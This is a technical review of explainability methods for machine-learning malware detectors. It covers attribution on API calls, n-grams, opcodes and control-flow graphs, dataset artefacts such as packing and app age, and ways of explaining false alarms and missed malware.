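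Even when a detector has learned nothing spurious, a high score on an API call doesn't show which code makes the call. Many apps contain advertising libraries written by other companies, and a call that reads the phone's identity number may come from one of these. The score also doesn't show the call's arguments. A messaging app passes sendTextMessage a number that the user chose, while FakeInstaller passes it a premium-rate number. Soi and colleagues mention an SVM by Han and colleagues that represents each call by its name, arguments and return type, which would help distinguish these two uses.

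Finally, the call may never run. Melis and colleagues point out that attackers can easily add dead code, which never executes, to mislead a detector. Soi and colleagues scan the call graph from the app's entry points, where the user or the system can start it. This should exclude code that nothing calls, but not a call that runs only under a condition that never occurs.

### Byte n-grams

N-grams require no parser, and a detector can use each one as a separate feature. *Interpreting Machine Learning Malware Detectors Which Leverage N-gram Analysis* (2020) explains three such detectors. Reading the weights was enough to explain the logistic regression. The random forest took slightly more work, and the neural network took much more. LRP gave the relevance of each n-gram to the network's output for one program, for a whole class or for the entire dataset. The researchers found it hard to say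 what an n-gram corresponds to without looking at a program that contains it.

The same byte n-gram can mean different things in different places. The four bytes 68 74 74 70 spell "http" in ASCII, which might be part of the address from which a program downloads malware, the address of a help page, or a standard text block in the file's resources. In Intel machine code, 68 is also the opcode for pushing a four-byte constant onto the stack, so the same bytes can begin an instruction. If the instruction starts one byte later, 74 74 is a conditional jump. Averaging the relevance of "http" across all malicious files would combine these cases into a single number.

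Short n-grams also occur by chance. *Towards interpreting ML-based automated malware detection models* (2021), a survey, notes that researchers set *n* to 2 or 3 when samples are long. There are 65,536 possible pairs of bytes, so a megabyte of encrypted data, whose bytes are nearly random, contains each pair about 16 times. A pair's presence in such a file therefore carries almost no information, whatever attribution score it gets. A given run of three bytes occurs by chance in about 6% of such files, and a given run of four in about 0.02%.

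Longer n-grams avoid most chance matches but are often redundant. The function name CreateServiceA has 14 characters and contains 11 overlapping four-byte n-grams. These nearly always occur together, so each may get only a small share of the credit. Adding up the scores of overlapping n-grams would help if the analyst knows they come from the same string.

An analyst can look up an n-gram in the file to see where it occurs, but can't always tell which occurrence mattered. If "http" appears once in an address and once in an instruction, a detector that records only presence represents both with a single 1. No attribution method can divide that feature's score between the two places, because the network received them as one input.

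### Sequences of API calls

Every API call in a recording of a running program was actually made, which removes one of the doubts about API lists. Networks trained on such behaviour have performed well, but Galli, La Gatta and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainability in AI-based Behavioral Malware Detection Systems* that the networks' lack of explainability prevents their use in practice.

A sequence also preserves order, but attribution scores may not show whether order mattered. Suppose that a detector outputs 1 if a program reads a file and later sends data over the network, and 0 otherwise. Replacing either call with a padding symbol reduces the output to 0, so SHAP with padding as the baseline gives each call 0.5. SHAP would give the same scores for a detector that requires both calls in any order. Swapping the calls would distinguish the two detectors, since only the first one's output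 would change.

Many swaps and deletions would produce inputs unlike the classifier's training data, though. A Windows program that injects code into another process typically opens that process, reserves memory in it, writes the code there and starts it. If an attribution method replaces the first call with padding, the program appears to write into a process it never opened.

Repetition also dilutes the scores. If ransomware encrypts 1,000 files, the credit for the call that writes files may be spread over 1,000 entries in the recording. Summing the scores by function name solves this but discards the positions, which were the reason for using a sequence.

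What a file-write call does depends mostly on its arguments, which specify where the data goes and what it contains. If the network receives only function names, saving a document and overwriting it with encrypted data can look alike. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) mentions a detector, DMalNet, that encodes both names and arguments. An explanation of such a detector could at least refer to the arguments.

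### Opcodes and their operands

The same problem is more severe for opcodes. On Android, the opcode invoke-virtual calls a method of an object, and its operands specify which method and which arguments. Depending on those operands, it can send a text message or append a word to a sentence. On Intel processors, the opcode xor can decrypt data, but compilers also use it constantly to set a register to zero. An analyst can use a high score on either opcode to decide where to look, but not to determine what the program does there.

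The operands of Android's invoke instructions also supply API features. Soi and colleagues describe earlier detectors that recovered API calls by scanning an app's code for these instructions. A network that receives only opcodes therefore lacks the names that make API explanations readable. DAMD is such a network. Its highlighted opcodes led Warnecke and colleagues to the code that intercepts messages in GoldDream. The researchers could identify that behaviour from the surrounding code, but the network had received only the opcodes.

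Horie (2023), in *Evaluation of Performance and Interpretability of a Malware Detection Method*, built a detector that reads operands as well as opcodes. One recurrent network combines the opcode and operands of each instruction into a vector, a second combines the instructions in each function, and a third combines the functions in the file. Attention weights show which instructions and functions contributed most. To limit the vocabulary, Horie replaced nearly all numbers with one symbol and, on Android, all text constants with another. The detector can therefore distinguish sending a message from appending a word, but it can't tell whether the message goes to a premium-rate number or a friend's number.

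Horie also proposed checking explanations without a human analyst, by removing the highlighted functions from malicious programs and testing whether a second, separately trained detector then classifies fewer of the programs as malware. For Windows programs, Horie used MalConv as the second detector and overwrote each highlighted function with a one-byte instruction that halts the program. As a control, he removed the same number of other functions at random, in five separate draws.

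| Functions removed | Malware detected without the highlighted functions | Malware detected without random functions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| One | 54.7% | 57.7–60.1% |
| Two | 57.3% | 60.9–61.8% |
| 10% of functions | 55.2% | 57.6–58.5% |
| 20% of functions | 50.3% | 51.0–53.6% |

Removing the highlighted functions always lowered detection more than removing random ones, but the difference was small. Removing one random function caused about three quarters of the drop caused by removing a highlighted one. In every series, detection was higher after two removals than after one, which suggests that much of the drop comes from altering the program at all. Horie did not match the random functions to the highlighted ones by size. If attention favours long functions, removing them overwrites more bytes, and that alone could explain the difference.

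In the Android test, removing functions did not lower detection. The second detector, DexRay, caught 90.6% of 188 malicious apps before any removal and between 92.5% and 94.7% afterwards, whichever functions were removed. Horie suspects that the tool used to unpack and rebuild the apps affected the results, since DexRay had caught only 78% of the malware in its original form. If rebuilding an app makes it look malicious to DexRay, the test can't show much about the effect of removing functions.

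Even with a better tool, this check, unlike a deletion test, wouldn't show whether the first detector relied on the highlighted code. A fall in the second detector's output indicates that another model associates that code with malware, but two detectors can agree because they learned the same dataset artefact. Running the first detector on the altered files as well would test its reliance directly, but Horie reports only the second detector's results.

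### Control-flow graphs

A control-flow graph divides a program into basic blocks, which are sequences of instructions without a jump in between, and connects each block to those that can run next. A graph neural network (GNN) gives every block a vector that summarises its instructions. In each layer, it combines a block's vector with those of its neighbours, so after three layers the vector reflects blocks up to three steps away. The network then merges all the vectors into one and uses it to classify the program.

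An explanation of a GNN usually assigns a weight to each edge. The edges with the highest weights form a subgraph, and researchers judge it by two measures of fidelity. If *G* is the whole graph, *G_s* the highlighted subgraph and *f* the network's output for the predicted class, then over *N* programs

fidelity⁺ = (1/*N*) Σ [*f*(*G*) − *f*(*G* without *G_s*)],

fidelity⁻ = (1/*N*) Σ [*f*(*G*) − *f*(*G_s*)].

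A high fidelity⁺ means the subgraph is necessary for the verdict, and a low fidelity⁻ means it is sufficient. The two measures can conflict when either of two routines is enough for the verdict, as in the either-call detector. A subgraph that contains only one of the routines then has the ideal fidelity⁻ of 0, but its fidelity⁺ is also 0, the worst result.

Shokouhinejad and colleagues compared five explanation methods on a GNN for Windows programs. GNNExplainer searches for edge weights that preserve the prediction and repeats this search for every program. PGExplainer trains a separate network to produce such weights, so it can explain new programs without a new search. The other three methods were integrated gradients, plain gradients and guided backpropagation.

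The main test gave the GNN only the highlighted subgraph and measured how often it still classified the program correctly. The three gradient-based methods did best, followed by PGExplainer and then GNNExplainer. The gradient-based methods also had better fidelity scores.

The results also depended on how the researchers turned edge weights into a subgraph. Taking the highest-weighted edges often produces disconnected fragments, unlike the graphs the GNN was trained on. Shokouhinejad and colleagues therefore proposed Greedy Edge-wise Composition, which starts from the highest-weighted edge and repeatedly adds the highest-weighted remaining edge that touches the subgraph. With GNNExplainer, this nearly doubled the accuracy for subgraphs that kept less than 90% of the edges, although the weights were the same. A method can therefore do badly on this test because its subgraphs are fragmented,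 even if its weights are reasonable. But if a program has suspicious routines in two distant places, a connected subgraph has to include everything along a path between them or leave one out.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because the dataset is imbalanced. It has 2,146 malicious programs and only 510 benign ones, although Shokouhinejad and colleagues call it balanced. If the test programs have the same proportions, a GNN would be right 81% of the time if it labelled every small subgraph "malicious" and 19% of the time if it labelled them all "benign". Differences between methods may partly reflect which label the GNN gives to their subgraphs by default.

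To test consistency, the researchers made 20 slightly altered copies of each graph by removing a few random blocks or edges. Their formula removes 17 edges from a graph with 1,000, for example. They kept the copies that received the same label and had a similar internal representation, explained them, and recorded the range of the fidelity scores. The range was generally narrow for fidelity⁺ and somewhat wider for fidelity⁻.

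This shows that the explanations' quality was stable, but not that their content was. If a method highlights one routine in the original and a different one in the altered copy, and both explanations have a fidelity⁺ of 0.4, the method scores as perfectly consistent. An analyst would be more interested in whether it highlights the same blocks each time, which Warnecke and colleagues' overlap measure could show.

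Shokouhinejad and colleagues also combined the two best methods, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, into one called RankFusion. If the two methods rank an edge similarly, RankFusion uses the larger of the two rank values. Otherwise, it uses the value from whichever method was more accurate for subgraphs of that size. RankFusion was more accurate than either method at every subgraph size, although the researchers call the gain over integrated gradients modest.

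RankFusion includes guided backpropagation, which, according to Sarpong and Commey, fails the check in which researchers randomise a network's weights. That result comes from image networks and may not carry over to GNNs. If it does, part of RankFusion's ranking depends on the shape of the graph and not on what the network learned. Repeating the comparison with a randomised GNN would settle this.

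### From blocks to single instructions

A basic block can contain dozens of instructions, and the GNN receives one vector for all of them. In *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks*, Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026) point out that a score for the block can't be traced to any one of its instructions, so they build a larger graph in which every instruction is a node.

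Such graphs are often too big to process, so the method first merges neighbouring blocks to shrink the control-flow graph, trains a GNN on the result and uses integrated gradients to select about 10% of the nodes. It then expands these nodes into their instructions, trains a second GNN on the instruction graphs and explains the second GNN in the same way.

Higgins and colleagues define fidelity by labels instead of outputs, as the share of programs whose label changes. In the setting they consider best for explanations, the results were:

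| | Blocks | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Label changes when the highlighted part is missing (fidelity⁺) | 67.5% | 3.0% |
| Label changes when only the highlighted part remains (fidelity⁻) | 8.3% | 4.2% |

The explanations are good by both measures at the block level, but at the instruction level the highlighted part is nearly always sufficient and almost never necessary. The published error rates are consistent with a test set of only 142 programs, so 3% is about four programs.

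Higgins and colleagues treat this contrast as a success. They combine the two fidelity measures into one score for each level, subtract the instruction score from the block score, and regard a larger difference as better. They reason that the first stage has already isolated the important region, so removing a small part of it shouldn't change the label. This reasonably explains the low fidelity⁺, but the difference is a poor measure of quality. It was 0.713 in this setting, and it would rise to 0.770 if removing the highlighted instructions never changed a label. A second stage that chose instructions at random could therefore score as well or better. Comparing the highlighted instructions with random ones from the same region would show whether the second stage adds anything.

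High sufficiency with low necessity suggests that the evidence is spread throughout the selected region. That evidence could be many malicious instructions or a general style of code. All the benign programs came from one collection and all the malicious ones from another, so differences between the compilers used for each collection would be enough to separate the classes.

The researchers also computed fidelity only for programs that the GNNs classified correctly, so the results don't show how well the method would explain false alarms or missed malware.

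Finally, the second GNN's explanations are finer, but its input is less detailed. To save memory, it receives only part of each instruction's opcode and none of its operands. If the explanation highlights a call instruction, an analyst can open the program at that point and find, say, a call to a function that deletes files. The function's name may convince him that the explanation is right, but that name was not part of the network's input.

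## Audits that use explanations to find dataset artefacts

Whether a high-scoring feature is a dataset artefact depends on how researchers collected the training data, so explaining a classifier's output for a single program isn't enough to tell. In an audit, researchers explain the output for many programs and check the features that keep ranking highest against the origin of the files.

### How artefacts get into a dataset

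Malicious and benign programs often come from different places. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) analyses AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps. About 80% of them come from Google Play, but among the apps that at least ten antivirus products flag, about 70% come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who samples both classes at random therefore gets most benign apps from one store and most malicious apps from others, and any trace of the store helps a classifier separate the classes.

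Packing creates a similar imbalance. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020), the large study that Raff and Nicholas describe, examined files that a security company had analysed for its customers over three years. About 75% of the malicious files were packed, compared with at most 50% of the benign ones. The researchers' experimental dataset at first had another imbalance, with 4,005 benign library files (DLLs) and only 598 malicious ones. They removed all the DLLs before training.

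Antivirus labels can make the problem worse. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a fresh Windows 10 installation, packed them with the commercial packer Themida and submitted them to VirusTotal. More than ten antivirus products flagged 564 of them. A dataset maker who relied on those results would label harmless programs as malware, and a classifier trained on the labels would learn to treat packing as a sign of malware.

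Malware and benign apps often differ in collection date too, because researchers reuse old malware collections but can easily download new benign apps. *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2022) lists six Android studies with this problem. One is Fan and colleagues' comparison of explanation methods, which uses malware from 2010–2017 and benign apps from 2019–2020. Some of the features that LIME successfully identified in that comparison may have indicated an app's age.

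### Why a held-out test set can't reveal them

Researchers usually shuffle a collection and set part of it aside for testing. The test files then contain any artefact in about the same proportions as the training files. Suppose that 90% of benign files and 10% of malicious files carry some trace of where the benign files came from. If the classes are equally large, a classifier that checks only for this trace has an accuracy of

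½ × P(trace | benign) + ½ × P(no trace | malicious) = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.9

on both sets. If half the programs in each class carry the trace elsewhere, the same classifier is right only 50% of the time. Repeating the split with different test files doesn't help, since they all come from the same collection.

Aghakhani and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a random forest on 3,956 unpacked benign programs and 3,956 packed malicious ones. The forest wrongly flagged 23.4% of packed benign programs as malicious. Its training data had no programs of this kind, and a test set with the same composition would have had none either. The forest had evidently learned more than packing, since it didn't flag all of them.

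In another experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues used one group of packers for the benign programs and a different group for the malicious ones. The resulting classifier labelled new programs by their packer, whether or not the programs were malicious. The published results are for random forests, but the researchers report similar findings for neural networks, including MalConv.

### What explanations reveal about collection dates

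Liu and colleagues asked why so many Android detectors reach an accuracy of around 99%. They took 33,000 malicious and 132,000 benign apps from AndroZoo, spread over 2010–2020, and trained detectors on subsets with different dates. They explained the verdicts and counted how often the ten highest-ranked features included one that Google had added to Android during this period. An app released before the addition is unlikely to have such a feature. For the linear detector Drebin, the results were:

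| Years of malware | Years of benign apps | Accuracy | Malware with an added feature in the top ten | Benign apps with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 92.4% | 33% | 49% |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 92.6% | 14% | 11% |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 95.4% | 48% | 67% |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 99.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 99.3% | 18% | 90% |

Accuracy was highest when the classes came from different years, and in those cases added features ranked highly mainly for the newer class. For example, a component for displaying Google's advertisements, which dates from 2013, counted towards whichever class was newer, benign or malicious.

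When the detectors trained on mismatched dates were then tested on apps with the dates reversed, accuracy fell to 14.2% for the detector trained on old malware and to 9.7% for the one trained on new malware. A detector that ignored dates should do no worse than guessing, which would give 50%. This is strong evidence that both detectors relied on the apps' age, and it holds even if the explanations are wrong.

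Neural networks had the same problem. A fully connected network with only 154 features was 98.6% accurate on old malware and new benign apps. For 82% of the benign apps but under 1% of the malware, LIME's top ten features included at least one from Liu and colleagues' list of additions to Android. Choosing fewer features had therefore not removed the information about dates. Some of Drebin's other top features also mattered only when the benign apps were recent, although none of them was on the list.

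### Decision trees that imitate a classifier

Averaging explanations of single files is one way to audit a classifier. Another is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the classifier's outputs. TRUSTEE, a tool that Jacobs and colleagues published in 2022, produces a decision tree for this purpose. The main measure of such a tree *T* is its fidelity to the classifier *f*, the share of programs on which the two agree:

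fidelity = (1/*N*) × (number of programs *x* with *T*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)).

A surrogate tree gives each feature one importance score for the whole dataset, whereas an attribution method scores the features of one file. The tree needs no baseline, and it can branch on a missing feature, to which integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives a score of 0. But the tree is a different model and may arrive at the same classifications in a different way. If two features are nearly duplicates, the tree needs only one of them, which may not be the one the classifier uses. A developer whose program is wrongly flagged can follow its path through the tree, but that path explains the tree's output and only suggests why the classifier flagged the program.

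In May 2026, *Beyond the Wrapper* applied TRUSTEE to the programs that Aghakhani and colleagues had collected. Each experiment used 4,396 packed malicious programs and about as many benign ones. The benign programs came in six mixes, with the packed share rising from 0% to 100%. The main classifier was TabNet, a neural network for tables of features, which received about 56,500 features per program. The researchers trained it five times on each mix, and its accuracy was above 90%. They then looked up the top features of TRUSTEE's decision trees in the program files.

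When no benign program was packed, the top feature in four of the five runs was the string "QQSV", which occurred in 69% of the benign programs and about 8% of the malicious ones. These four letters are also the machine code for four push instructions, which the researchers traced to Microsoft's compiler. Packing hides such code. Once some benign programs were packed, the top features were mostly byte sequences from digital certificates. When 40% of the benign programs were packed, one such sequence occurred in 63% of the benign programs and 4% of the malicious ones. Certificate bytes stayed on top even when every program was packed. Fragments of text from installers and function names also ranked highly.

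The researchers conclude that 85–90% of the important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. That figure depends on how they sorted the features. They counted opcode sequences as behaviour but "QQSV" as an artefact, although it stands for a sequence of four instructions that would have counted as behaviour if written as an opcode n-gram.

The study also gives no fidelity figures, so it is unclear how closely the trees' predictions match the classifiers'. In the mix with 40% packed benign programs, labelling a program benign whenever it contains the certificate sequence gives about 80% accuracy. TabNet's accuracy was above 90%, so its predictions must differ from this rule's on at least roughly a tenth of the programs. The tree's other branches may reduce this disagreement, but we can't tell without a fidelity figure.

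The researchers repeated the audit with XGBoost, and certificate bytes again had the highest importance in most mixes. For the mix without packed benign programs, however, the published top features and all five importance scores are identical to TabNet's, probably because of a copying error. On EMBER's features, two of the three trees gave all the importance to a single feature. In one case it was the import of GetDC, a function programs use to draw on the screen. The researchers conclude that the classifier itself relied on one feature. But XGBoost was more than 95% accurate, which it could hardly achieve by checking for GetDC alone, so the tree was more likely a poor imitation of the classifier.

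### Measuring attribution on unused bytes

A 2025 audit tried to measure how much byte-based networks rely on artefacts. Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, applied integrated gradients to MalConv and to a five-layer network of the kind Coull and Gardner studied, both trained on EMBER's files. For each region of a file, they computed its share of the squared attribution scores,

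*r* = ‖IG_region‖² / ‖IG‖²,

and averaged this over 210 malicious and 210 benign files. Besides the code section, they measured the DOS header and the slack bytes, which fill the gaps between sections.

| Region | MalConv, benign | MalConv, malicious | Five layers, benign | Five layers, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOS header | 4.9% | 7.1% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Slack bytes | 25.7% | 9.1% | 40.8% | 11.2% |
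| Code | 53.9% | 51.1% | 48.0% | 55.3% |

Perasso and colleagues suggest that the networks may focus too much on unused space. Slack bytes receive a large share of the attribution in benign files, but the baseline was an empty file. They can therefore receive attribution even if they don't help the network tell the classes apart, as with the DOS header in Demetrio and colleagues' study.

All the benign test files also came from the system folder of one Windows 11 installation. Microsoft's build tools may leave more slack than the tools used to build the malware, so the difference between the classes could be an artefact of the audit's dataset.

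Squaring the scores also gives a few large scores more weight than many small ones. One byte with a score of 0.5 contributes 0.25, while 100 bytes with scores of 0.01 together contribute only 0.01, although their unsquared scores add up to twice as much. Squaring also removes the sign, so a large share doesn't show whether a region pushed the classification towards "malicious" or "benign". A more direct test would be to overwrite the slack bytes, which the program doesn't use, and run the networks again.

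### When a high score points to an artefact

A feature can be informative without being malicious. Certificate bytes were about 15 times as common in the benign programs as in the malicious ones, and analysts also find signatures informative. Arp and colleagues point out that whether a correlation is spurious or valid can depend on what the system is for. A missing signature is a reasonable clue for a tool that ranks files for analysts to review, but in a tool that blocks programs automatically, it would penalise small developers who don't sign their software.

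Conversely, a feature that sounds relevant can reflect an artefact. The Android call getDeviceId reads a phone's identity number, which spyware might do, so few analysts would question a high score for it. But in 2017 Google advised developers to stop using the call. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Drebin gave it an average importance of 0.44 for malware when the malware was older than the benign apps, but −0.03 when the malware was newer, so much of the call's apparent relevance came from the apps' age.

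A deprecated feature isn't always an artefact, though. When both classes came from 2018–2020, 90% of malicious apps still had a removed or deprecated feature in their top ten, compared with 37% of benign ones. Since both classes came from the same period, a gap of several years between them can't explain the difference. Malware may use old functions more often, in which case the feature is a real clue.

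An artefact can also be present in the data without affecting the classifier, and conditional SHAP may still credit it. Arp and colleagues examined the training data of VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code, and found that some buffer sizes occurred almost only in safe code. They concluded that the network relied on artefacts such as these sizes, because LRP gave high scores to the symbols that stand for numbers. However, VulDeePecker's preprocessing replaces each number with a generic symbol such as INT1, so the network can't distinguish a buffer size of 100 from one of 1,024. It may still rely on other artefacts.

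### Removing the artefact and retraining

A stronger check is to remove or balance the suspected artefact, retrain the classifier and compare its performance. Arp and colleagues did this for two systems that identify the author of source code. The data came from a programming competition in which 204 people solved the same eight problems. Many contestants pasted personal templates into every solution and left parts of them unused. Removing this unused code from the test files reduced accuracy by 48%, so both systems had relied on it heavily. When the researchers also removed it from the training files and retrained the systems, accuracy was only 6–7% below the original level. The other features contained nearly enough information to match the original accuracy, but the original systems had not made full use of them.

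Arp and colleagues also varied the origin of Android malware. They first trained Drebin on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores. One of the five strongest signs of a benign app was the address play.google.com. When they replaced the malware with samples from Google Play and retrained Drebin, its detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. This suggests that Drebin had partly learned to recognise the store. But malware that gets into Google Play may also be harder to detect, so the artefact may not account for the whole drop. Testing both versions of Drebin on the same Google Play malware would separate the two explanations.

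Balancing one artefact may leave others in place. Aghakhani and colleagues added packed benign programs to their training data, spread evenly over several packers, and false positives and false negatives both stayed relatively low. When they left one packer out of the training data and tested on programs packed with it, the false positive rate rose to 43.7% for tElock, 47.5% for PECompact and 83.1% for kkrunchy. The classifier had learned to handle particular packers rather than packing in general. The same problem could affect the fully packed mix in *Beyond the Wrapper*, which balanced the share of packed programs between benign and malicious software but did not balance the packers. Some packers, including PECompact, occur mostly in that collection's malicious programs.

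Retraining is most informative when the test uses newer files from another source. If performance on these files falls without the suspected feature, the feature was probably a real clue, but if it stays the same or improves, the feature was of no use there. Both classifiers need to be tested on the same files, because malware changes over time and even a classifier free of artefacts will get worse. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Pendlebury and colleagues in which the F1 of Android detectors fell from 90% to 58% after several biases, including unrealistic dates, were removed.

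Neither of the two recent audits includes such a test. Perasso and colleagues did not retrain their networks. *Beyond the Wrapper* retrained its classifiers on each mix but did not compare them on a common set of newer programs. A suitable set would include signed and unsigned programs in both classes, to test whether certificate bytes help the classifier or cause false alarms.

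## What it would take to explain a misclassified program

An audit can show that a classifier relies on signatures or traces of packing across a whole dataset, but a developer whose installer it has flagged needs an explanation of one wrong verdict. Suppose that his installer is harmless, packed and unsigned, and that the classifier works in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that a file is malicious. This is the same quantity as the logit. The attribution scores are:

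| | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 |
| High-entropy section | +1.5 |
| No signature | +1.0 |
| Few imports | +0.8 |
| Ordinary resources | −0.3 |
| Total | 1.0 |

A total of 1.0 means a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73, so the classifier raises a false alarm.

### Four questions about one false alarm

To keep the arithmetic simple, this classifier just adds up the features' scores, and removing a feature removes its score, so the explanation is exact. It shows which features moved the output, but the developer may also want to know what those features do in his program, why the classifier weighs them as it does, and what change would have led to the right verdict.

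The high-entropy section contains the compressed files that the installer puts on the user's disk. An encrypted password stealer could have the same entropy and would get the same +1.5. Somebody has to open the section to find out which it contains.

The scores also don't show where the +1.5 came from. Suppose it is the natural logarithm of how many times more common high-entropy sections are in malicious training files than in benign ones. If 45% of the malicious files and 10% of the benign ones have such a section, the ratio is 4.5 and its logarithm is 1.5. The 10% may be accurate, in which case the score is right and the developer's program happens to be among that 10%. Or the dataset's makers may have collected too few packed benign programs. The attribution scores are the same in both cases. But if the real share is 30%, the score should be ln(45/30) = 0.4, which would bring the total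 to −0.1 and the probability to 0.48, and there would be no false alarm.

Signing the installer would remove 1.0 and bring the total to 0, a probability of 0.5. That isn't enough if the classifier flags files at 0.5 or above, as MalConv does. Unpacking the installer would restore its import table and lower its entropy, bringing the total to −1.3 and the probability to 0.21. The list of scores doesn't show that these two features change together. With a neural network, the developer couldn't even rely on subtracting scores to predict the new total, as with the earlier detector that needs both calls.

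Higgins and colleagues call an explanation factual if it identifies the parts of the input that affected the verdict, and counterfactual if it finds a minimal change that would alter it. Attribution scores are factual explanations, but a developer who wants to get rid of a false alarm needs a counterfactual one.

A full explanation of the false alarm would need a faithful account of the classifier's computation and a mapping from its features to the program's functions and behaviour. It would also need independent ground truth from reverse engineering, a way to trace the verdict to the training data, and a test that edits the program without breaking it. Manthena and colleagues list seven criteria for explanations, including fidelity to the model and stability across similar files, but none involves tracing a verdict to the training data or running an edited program.

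### Why missed malware is harder to explain

A classifier may miss a malicious program because the evidence was not in its input. MalConv, for instance, ignores anything beyond the first 2 MB of a file. Suppose a 3 MB program has its malicious code in the last 500 KB. Overwriting that code with zeros would make the program harmless but leave MalConv's input unchanged. Every attribution method must therefore give both versions the same scores, apart from random variation.

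Encrypted code reaches the classifier only as nearly random bytes. Any score those bytes receive reflects their randomness, not what the code does once the program decrypts it.

Other evidence disappears when software turns the file into features. *FINER* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023) points out that attribution can't recover anything lost at this stage, such as the function names that EMBER's hashing merges.

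An analyst who suspects that packing has hidden the evidence can unpack the file and classify it again. In *Obfuscation-Resilient Executable Payload Extraction From Packed Malware*, Cheng, Ming and colleagues (2021) rebuilt 155,811 malicious programs with their tool API-Xray and report that this substantially improved the detection rate for 7,514 unknown or new variants. If a classifier flags the rebuilt file but not the original, packing is a likely cause of the miss. Rebuilding could also explain the difference, because it changes the program's headers and sections. Horie's Android experiment suggested that rebuilding alone can affect a detector.

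Some explanation systems don't cover missed malware. In FINER, any file that the classifier labels benign gets an all-zero explanation by definition. He and colleagues reason that an explanation of why a file looks normal would mostly point to common functions that malicious programs also have. This is sensible for benign files, but it leaves an analyst investigating missed malware with an empty explanation.

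### Comparing a missed file with a relative

An explanation of why a classifier missed a piece of malware has to show which features were absent, which requires a suitable comparison. Suppose a classifier detects one member of a malware family but misses a newer variant. The variant encrypts the address of its control server and looks up a suspicious function only at run time, so the function's name no longer appears in the import table.

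| | Detected relative | Missed variant | Variant's score against an empty file | Variant's score against the relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 | −2.0 | | |
| Import for running code in another process | +1.8 | absent | 0 | −1.8 |
| Entry that starts the program with Windows | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 | 0 |
| Readable server address | +1.0 | absent | 0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 2.0 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −2.8 |

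The classifier gives the relative a 0.88 probability of being malicious and the variant 0.31. With an empty file as the baseline, the explanation lists only the startup entry, which counts towards "malicious" and so can't explain why the classifier missed the variant. If the relative is the baseline instead, the explanation lists the two pieces of evidence that the variant lacks.

In 2021, Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE*, automated a comparison of this kind. Their system looks for drifting files, meaning files unlike anything in the training data. It trains an encoder *f*, a network that compresses a file's features into a few numbers, so that files from the same family end up close together and files from different families far apart. For a new file, it measures the distance *d_i* to the centre of each known family *i* and computes

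*A_i* = |*d_i* − median_*i*| / MAD_*i*.

Here median_*i* is the median distance of the family's training files from their centre, and MAD_*i* measures how much those distances vary. A file counts as drifting if *A_i* is above 3.5 for every family.

To explain a drifting file, CADE takes the nearest family's centre *c* and, as a reference, the training file closest to that centre. It then searches for a small set of features *m* that minimises

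‖*f*(*x_m*) − *c*‖,

where *x_m* is the drifting file with the features in *m* replaced by the reference file's values. A penalty keeps the set small.

Yang and colleagues also tried the more usual method of searching for features that move a file across the decision boundary. It failed because drifting files are often so far from the boundary that no small change moves them across, leaving no signal about which features matter.

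The explanations were tested on Android malware from the FakeDoc family, which was left out of the training data. CADE selected about 45 of 1,340 features per file, and replacing them reduced the average distance to the nearest family from 5.36 to 0.07. Replacing the boundary method's features reduced it to 3.96, and replacing random features left it at 5.42. Replacing CADE's features moved 97.6% of the files across the boundary, while the other methods moved none. On network attacks, CADE reduced the distance by 80%, but only 1.4% of the samples crossed the boundary. The distance test favours CADE because CADE selects features to minimise that same distance.

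For one FakeDoc file, CADE selected 42 features that distinguished the file from the nearest family, GingerMaster. The file had 27 of them, many related to sending and reading text messages, which fits FakeDoc because it signs victims up for paid services by text message. Each feature is either present or absent, so the other 15 must be ones that the GingerMaster reference had and the file lacked. A baseline of zeros could not have given those 15 a score. They might be the most useful part of the explanation for missed malware, but the published example lists only the 27.

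Yang and colleagues also looked at Tinba, a banking trojan that a security company had seen evade machine-learning detectors. CADE compared it with the nearest known family, Wabot, and selected 45 features. Tinba used the packer UPX, imported an encryption library and enabled an option that lets a program use more than 2 GB of memory. Yang and colleagues suggest that this option, which 64-bit compilers turn on by default, partly explains how Tinba evaded detection, since most Windows malware is 32-bit.

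This conclusion goes further than the evidence. CADE's encoder is separate from the detectors that missed Tinba, so the comparison shows how Tinba differs from Wabot but not which differences affected a detector. An analyst could use CADE's reference file as the baseline for integrated gradients or SHAP on the detector itself.

CADE does better at linking errors to the training data. Yang and colleagues trained a detector on the Drebin dataset and tested it on a newer collection, where its F1 was only 0.70. They labelled the 100 files that CADE ranked as drifting most and retrained the detector with them included, which raised F1 to 0.91. Using 100 files chosen by an earlier method, Transcend, raised it only to 0.71. Gaps in the training data had evidently caused many of the errors. A random selection of 100 files would have been a useful control, because any newer files might have helped.

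For the packed installer, a simple count of similar training files might be enough. If the training data contains 9,000 malicious files with high entropy, few imports and no signature, but only 40 benign ones, the developer learns how rarely such files were benign in training, which no attribution score could show. Higgins and colleagues describe a more elaborate link to known files. Their system, SubMatch, collects important pieces of program graphs from known benign and malicious files and searches for them in new ones.

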